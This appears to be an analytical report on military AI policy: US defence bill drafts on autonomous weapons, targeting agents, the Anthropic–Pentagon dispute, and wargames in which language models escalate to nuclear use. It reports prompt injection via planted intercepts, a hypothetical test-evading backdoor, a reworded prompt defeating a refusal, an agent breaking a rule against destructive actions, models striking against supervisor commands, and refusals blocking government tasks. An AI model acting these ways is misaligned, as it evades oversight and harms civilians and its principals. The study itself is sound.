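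The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer simply drop it. It would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The reach of that ban depends on the word "appropriate", which is undefined. A separate clause would keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

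Staffing is a more practical worry. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. After the cuts to the civilian-harm teams before Minab, it is hard to be confident that an office facing such a cut could do the job Congress assigns it.

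The House committee's text is much less detailed. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and leaves most of the content to the department, but it usefully requires the policy to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force.

Neither text is law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version had only cleared its committee. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to bring the Senate version to the floor failed on 14 July with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*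 (2026) reports that they still had differences to settle.

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), who obtained the timetable, reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would create a similar one. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

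None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns human judgment, but one wouldn't expect a one-page memo about deadlines to cover it. The command could even help, because the version in the Senate draft would be responsible for doctrine and joint training, and someone has to set how old a sighting may be before a swarm must turn back. The danger is that if one operator goes from supervising two drones to supervising two hundred, each attack gets almost no human attention, even if the directive's wording stays the same.

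### Agents that propose targets

The current Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which excludes targeting software such as Maven. The Department of Defense's earlier *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not list this exclusion, although its title and rules already limited it to weapons.

Suppose an agent reads the intelligence, picks a building and proposes a missile, and an officer approves the proposal in ten seconds. Under the directive, the missile counts as semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review, because an operator has selected its target. The weapon stays in the category with the least scrutiny even though software may have done nearly all the selecting. The directive calls for data sources that staff can audit and understand, which is what the Minab reviewers needed, but this provision covers the weapon and not the target list.

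*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on an agent tool for US commanders and on continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond sorting information and "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions. Just Security says it is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories and wants the rewritten directive to settle this.

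"Within seconds" describes how fast options arrive, not how fast anyone can check them. If a tool produced an option every ten seconds and a careful check took ten minutes, 60 more options would arrive during each check. The commander would have to ignore most of them, hire many more reviewers, or skim. A slower tool that attached the evidence against each target might be more useful.

Other rules do apply to these agents. The law of war applies whatever software an officer uses, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods and the ability to switch a system off. The 2026 defence act also orders a common framework for assessing AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. The assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting agent used by 40 planners could go unassessed.

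In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Pentagon chief Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that drafts supply orders. For target selection it is wrong in many cases, because a building that has been on a target list for ten years can still be struck a day later.

### Whether language models belong in lethal decisions

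In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. One could argue more broadly that agents built on language models shouldn't have any part in lethal decisions, including the choice of targets. Directive 3000.09 contains most of the premises for this argument, even though it doesn't cover such agents.

The rule requires that a weapon work as expected against an adversary who adapts. Engineers can test a radar-hunting drone with many kinds of radio signal, but a language-model agent accepts any text, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what it might read. An enemy who knows that the agent reads intercepted messages can also write messages for it to find. A false report of a headquarters inside a clinic could fool a human analyst too, but an agent is also at risk of prompt injection, in which planted text changes its instructions.

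The requirement for explanations causes further difficulty. A person can check the documents that an agent cites, but the agent's account of why it ranked one building above another is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that nobody should rely on the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked". Companies also release new frontier models many times a year, so a six-month review by senior officials might approve a version that the supplier had already replaced.

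I would not trust such an agent to release a weapon on this evidence, and there seems to be little need for it.

When missiles are seconds away from a ship, narrow, thoroughly tested software can fire the defensive guns without understanding language. A person usually has time to make decisions that require broad knowledge, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school. The hard case is a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes while the enemy is jamming the radio. Even then, the unreliable radio link is a reason to set tighter limits on the weapon before launch.

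The argument is much weaker against agents that only help people decide. An agent assigned to look for evidence that each target was civilian might well have flagged the school in Minab. Its errors would also be less harmful. If it mistook a barracks for a school, a person would lose some time checking, whereas children could die if an agent that proposes targets mistook a school for a barracks. So there is a good case for letting language models challenge targets long before letting them add any.

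### Who authorised the force

The opposing case begins with the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which suggest a single decision with one point at which a person is involved. In practice, different people write the rules of engagement, put a site on a target list, and choose the weapon and the time. Just Security says the popular phrases confuse what a machine can do with what a military allows it to do. A person who presses a button at the end may count as "in the loop" while knowing less than anyone involved earlier.

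On this view, the key question is who authorised the force, within what limits and with what knowledge. That person answers for the result, whether the weapon is a rifle or a swarm. The directive's duty of care fits this view, as does the White House memorandum, which holds commanders and agency heads accountable at every level of command. This view also explains how a commander can lawfully use a radar-hunting drone that no one controls after launch.

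This describes military decisions better than the loop does, and it would improve the tank example by directing attention to the limits the officer set. Its weakness is that accountability mostly works afterwards. It can deter carelessness, but it can't help a careful officer who approves a false entry. It also depends on an investigation, and the Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab.

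Each bill would give an investigator part of what they need. The House text would identify the person who authorised the strike, and the Senate draft would preserve the data used to select the target. With only the name, an investigator could find the officer who approved the Minab strike without learning whether anyone had shown that officer a recent photograph.

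## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may limit what a model is used for

A company that sells an AI model can limit its use through the sales contract, the model's training, or control of the computers that run it. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits for its military customers. The Pentagon rejected them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Anthropic has since won in one federal court and lost in another.

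### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had raised no security objection to those limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

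The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January, Hegseth's AI strategy memo required every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" provision.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. New contract language from the Pentagon had "made virtually no progress" on the two conditions, Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says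 he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for a ban that broad. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War*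 (2026), it covered Claude only where customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts. On the morning the letter arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about a deal and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic's contract terms prohibit a military unit from connecting Claude to armed drones and letting it choose and attack vehicles without human approval. But the company cannot see what military users type into Claude, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. It could then complain, go to court or decline to supply the next version. The terms can therefore stop the Pentagon from adopting such a use openly, but they do much less to prevent a unit from doing so secretly.

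Refusals trained into the model still work on the classified network, even without anyone at Anthropic watching. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a refusal depends on what the model can infer from the request. The drone unit could ask Claude only to label vehicles in a picture and check them against a list of features, then have ordinary software fire at any match. Such a request could resemble routine image analysis. The model might also refuse to help with a harmless training exercise that resembled a real attack.

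Technical control works best when the supplier runs the service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which scores requests for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each model before it goes into use, and after that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and to change it Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests.

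The Pentagon first justified the designation with a danger that did not exist. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. When Anthropic explained in court how deployment worked, government lawyers offered no evidence against its account and instead raised the concern that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

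That concern is harder to dismiss, because a supplier could train a model to behave well in tests and badly when given a cue the testers had not tried. But any AI supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one while it investigates, though this means falling behind.

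### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the one made under a 2010 procurement law aimed at "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She provisionally blocked it in March, and the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for continued use of Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

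Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon had also ignored its own safeguards, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment instead came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

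The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. That wording could cover Anthropic even if the company was not an adversary and meant no harm. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It answered the point about static models by saying that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

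The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Press reports in the record connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Lin's order records that, before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

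The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic because of its speech. The majority, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government business, and that the Pentagon acted only once the company had refused the contract term. Lin noted that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, while the private talks were still friendly. The timing fits both explanations, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same document. Michael's memo is better evidence, because it says that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both motives therefore seem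 to have been present, which makes it difficult to accept the majority's finding of no causal connection with speech.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" should require deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The two rulings are formally compatible, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

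Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands until it does. The government has discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's newer model.

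### The government's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, and military officers answer to them through the chain of command, but nobody elected Amodei. When a supplier forbids something lawful that a commander has ordered, its policy overrides the policy of people the public can vote out. Hegseth called this a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If Anthropic thinks the surveillance laws are out of date, it can ask Congress to change them, like anyone else.

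A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either condition. If a base came under attack, its commander might then have to reach an executive in California for approval, and that executive would know less about the classified situation than the people on the base. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and Amodei says the company doesn't want one, but even one such call in an emergency would be a serious problem.

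The limits of the conditions are unclear too. An analyst who searches purchased records for 50 contacts of a suspected spy is presumably not conducting mass surveillance, but it is unclear whether the same would be true of a search for 50,000. If a planning system combined models from five companies, a task that needed all five would have to satisfy the strictest of the companies' rules. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sided with the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

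In June the White House memorandum NSPM-11 limited what any AI vendor can do to systems it has sold. Whatever one thinks of Anthropic's conditions, a good reason for such a rule is that soldiers may die if a supplier switches off software they rely on, even over a serious complaint. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had moved to another provider.

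These arguments justify buying from someone else, which Amodei agreed was the Pentagon's right, but declaring the company a security risk requires further justification. The best reason offered is that Claude also reaches the Pentagon through other companies' products, as it did through Palantir's Maven, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove it. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors too. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument about convenience, but the 2018 law allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

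### Anthropic's case

Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He says in his statement that even fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. The PocketOS incident two months later supports his view of their reliability, since the agent that broke its rule against destructive actions was running Claude. There is little reason to trust a model to follow rules of engagement if it can break a plain rule during a routine software job.

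The judges who ruled against Anthropic made a similar point when explaining why the Pentagon might distrust the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". If a model is that unpredictable, it is also a poor choice for deciding whom to kill.

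One could argue that Anthropic should have warned the Pentagon and left the decision to it, just as an engine maker states a maximum temperature and an air force can exceed it in an emergency at its own risk. The comparison works fairly well for risks to troops, because commanders are responsible for their troops, but less well for risks to civilians near a target, who have no say in which risks an army takes.

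The surveillance condition depends on the state of the law. Amodei writes that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, the labour needed to analyse such records limited their use. If an analyst needs eight hours to turn them into a profile of one person, a million profiles take about 4,000 years of full-time work. If a model needed one minute per profile, a hundred copies would finish in about a week. Both projects could be equally lawful, although Congress has so far only had to consider the slow one.

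Progress in AI affects the two conditions differently. More reliable models weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, so that condition should include a test that models could pass for it to be lifted, but Amodei's statement gives none. More capable models make the surveillance problem worse, and only a change in the law would remove it. Relying on Anthropic for either condition is also risky, since it could drop both at any time.

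### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If the department has followed its January memo, every AI contract it has signed since then contains the "any lawful use" provision. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. Even without the apology, the memo would be weak evidence about OpenAI's contract, because a competitor wrote it in anger.

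How much a safety layer can do depends on who runs it and whether it can block requests. If the supplier runs the layer on its own servers and can block requests, the supplier has more power over a live operation than Anthropic had on a classified network, even if the contract permits every lawful use. If the Pentagon runs the layer and it can only record, it is much like the monitor in Claude Gov. A supplier can also sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, unless the contract requires the supplier to train the model not to refuse them. The Pentagon's worry about being refused in wartime therefore also applies to suppliers that accepted its wording.

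Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Whether "lawful" settles the matter

The phrase "any lawful use" does not settle the argument over weapons, because the law does not specify how much a person must decide before a weapon fires. Directive 3000.09 leaves this undefined, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so a supplier that accepts the phrase today also accepts whatever the next version permits. The law of war has firmer requirements for verifying targets, but it sets no minimum time that a person must spend on each one.

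Anthropic's condition would probably allow an officer to approve 200 of Claude's proposed targets in ten minutes, or three seconds each, because Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over weapons that involve no person, but did not address approvals by a person who has no time to think, which is closer to what happened at Minab.

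A contract could deal with this better by describing the procedure, for instance by requiring the system to record how long each approval took. If a Pentagon inspector, not the supplier, read those records, no company would gain a veto over operations, and the unit using the model would not be checking itself.

It would be even better if Congress set such terms. A law would bind every supplier, so no company could lose its military business for being the only one to insist on them. The Senate's draft defence bill already calls for records of how a weapon selected its targets, but not of how long anyone looked at those targets.

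## Simulated nuclear crises and the rule that people decide on launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). These promises mostly concern the order to launch and leave open how much of the advice behind it can come from a model. Researchers have had language models play national leaders in invented crises to find out what that advice might look like.

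### Three models and a 30-step ladder

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes the most detailed experiment. Payne set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

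On every turn both models assessed the situation and forecast the other side's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the rival's choice. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. For the action it had 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
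- a return to the starting positions
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps
- five steps around the nuclear threshold, from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to a tactical strike on a military target
- four steps in a nuclear campaign, some of them strikes and some of them threats
- strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the capital and population centres

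Of the 21 games, 95% reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached threats of strategic attack. The 95% includes games that reached any rung from the tactical strike upwards, and two of those rungs are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear moves rarely worked as deterrents, since the opponent de-escalated after only about a quarter of them.

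| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns it crossed the threshold every time. In one of these, a winner-takes-all contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won.

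Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a simulated accident. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would move the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder without telling the opponent that this was unintended. In one game GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident moved it three rungs up to strategic war. In the other it stopped one rung short, where any accident leads to strategic war, so its choice carried a 5% to 15% risk of an outcome it had avoided choosing. Payne takes this as evidence that safety training left some real restraint in GPT-5.2. That seems fair, but stopping one rung short is not much protection if accidents happen.

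### The forerunner and the newer tests

Payne's study follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without telling them they were in a simulation. Most of the models escalated, even when the story began without any conflict, and the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. The models tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

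*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models. In some cases, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk in those tests.

The largest test had less alarming results. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

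That 2% and Payne's 95% are closer than they look, because the 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The choices weren't independent, since one strike tends to bring another. But a rate that looks negligible for a single piece of advice can be alarming over a crisis in which leaders ask for advice thirty times.

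### How far to trust the games

The prompts shaped much of the models' behaviour. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched was arguably following its briefing. The scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes than the open-ended ones, so the change in GPT-5.2 could come from the deadline, the stakes or both. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate them. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests that the deadline caused the change, but those rounds don't appear to be among the 21 games he reports.

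The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Players lost forces in the fighting, but as Payne describes the rules, there was no penalty for civilian deaths.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out all of its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.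 Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, and presented it as a board game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The percentages are therefore not estimates of what a model would do in a real crisis, but the results show that a refusal can disappear when someone rewords the request.

A more basic complaint is that nothing is at stake for a model in a game, but this is also true of human players, so the fair comparison is with people in the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 by putting national-security experts and language models through the same US-China crisis. Payne says the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the people, while Touchent quotes a milder sentence from the study itself, which says that model responses "can be more aggressive" and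 change a good deal with the scenario. That wargame had no nuclear options, Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and Payne had no human players, so none of these studies can show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. People have used none in war since 1945, but that record comes from real crises, not from games that reward escalation. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, so some of the effect may come from the format.

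The best-supported finding is that the models' answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied by country. On average, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of that gap, but they can't explain why the same question gets different answers on the same day. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, because the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

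All of these studies used models that their makers have since replaced. A newer model might do better, but researchers would have to test it across many wordings, languages and deadlines before concluding that it does.

### Advice before the order

Even if only a president can order a launch and no software can send the order, AI models could still influence the warning, the list of options and how the few available minutes are used.

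A decision on launch starts with a warning of attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was right because he knew something that wasn't in the data on his screen, while the reviewers of the Minab target either lacked such knowledge or didn't use it.

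Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. If a real attack came once a century and a false alarm once every ten years, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. An officer who saw only "five launches detected" might remember this, but it would be harder to remember after reading a fluent page from a model that combined the satellite report with troop movements and the enemy leader's latest speech and concluded with high confidence that an attack was under way.

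Someone also has to draw up the options. If Payne's models had written the list, a president who asked for three choices might have received a conventional offensive, a nuclear threat and a tactical strike. The president could reject all three, but a person under pressure may well pick the mildest and see that as restraint. A small concession would have been missing from the list, even though nobody had deliberately hidden it. Models can also miss options for more ordinary reasons. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

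Lack of time makes both problems worse. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Once officers have confirmed a warning and reached the president, ten minutes or less may remain. That is enough time to read a summary but not to check what it is based on. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could come to carry out a model's proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would in effect leave the model in charge. GPT-5.2 also became most aggressive under a deadline, so a model that had seemed cautious in planning exercises might give very different advice in the last ten minutes.

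Some of this is easy to fix. Staff could ask a model the same question twenty times, in several wordings, and show the president how the answers varied. They could also require every list of options to include waiting and at least one concession. These measures suit a crisis that lasts for days, but would be hard to carry out with missiles already in the air.

### What the promises cover

The older American commitment covered more than the order to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers the warning and the options given to the president. In October 2024, a framework issued under NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI, prohibited US agencies from removing the human from those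 actions. An agency's own inspectors could have checked compliance by looking at which software fed the warning centre and who reviewed its output.

The Trump administration rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum behind that framework, in June 2026. The rescission doesn't authorise anyone to automate a launch. Congress had also declared in the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Because that principle covers only the execution of a decision, the wider promise about informing the president is now supported by little except the 2022 review, which doesn't bind a later administration.

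China and the United States first dealt with the question together in 2024. According to Brookings, their talks on military AI in Geneva that May were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post describes this as an understanding that only humans, not AI, should make that decision. It is a political statement with no inspections or penalty for breaking it, and it doesn't mention warnings or options.

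Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which members of both parties had already sought in 2023. If Congress passed the bill, this clause would bind the Pentagon by law, not just as one administration's policy, but it would not bind China or Russia. Committees of Congress could demand the launch procedures and question the officers who run them.

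The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. This matters because a president would probably choose between prepared plans. If a model had assigned 40 warheads to 40 places and the president approved "option B" in two minutes, a person would have decided on the launch, as the clause requires, without judging most of the targets. One argument for leaving targeting out is that a broadly worded ban could also stop planners from using a model to spot a hospital near an aim point.

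Trump and Xi then seem to have reached a wider and vaguer agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

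"Involved" is also weaker than "control". People were involved in the Minab strike at every stage, and a commander who starts a swarm and then goes to bed would also count as involved. On the most natural reading, the 2026 understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 one but requires less of the person.

### Checking another country's launch procedure

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program assessed a warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. China and the United States would not exchange complete copies of their models, and even if they did, the copies wouldn't show how the other side had connected them or how long its officers took to read the output.

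A state might also have a reason to break the rule that people decide on launch, or to pretend to break it. Payne cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that wanted to appear more threatening could hint that its response was automatic while telling diplomats that people were in charge.

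A communication channel is easier to check than human control of launch decisions, because either side can test the channel by calling it. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed that the United States and China add emergencies caused by AI to their crisis communication protocols and exercises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at their Washington summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel would also address a danger that Payne built into his games, in which the opponent saw an accidental escalation but could not know it was an accident. A call would not prove that the escalation was accidental, but it could give the other side a reason to wait.

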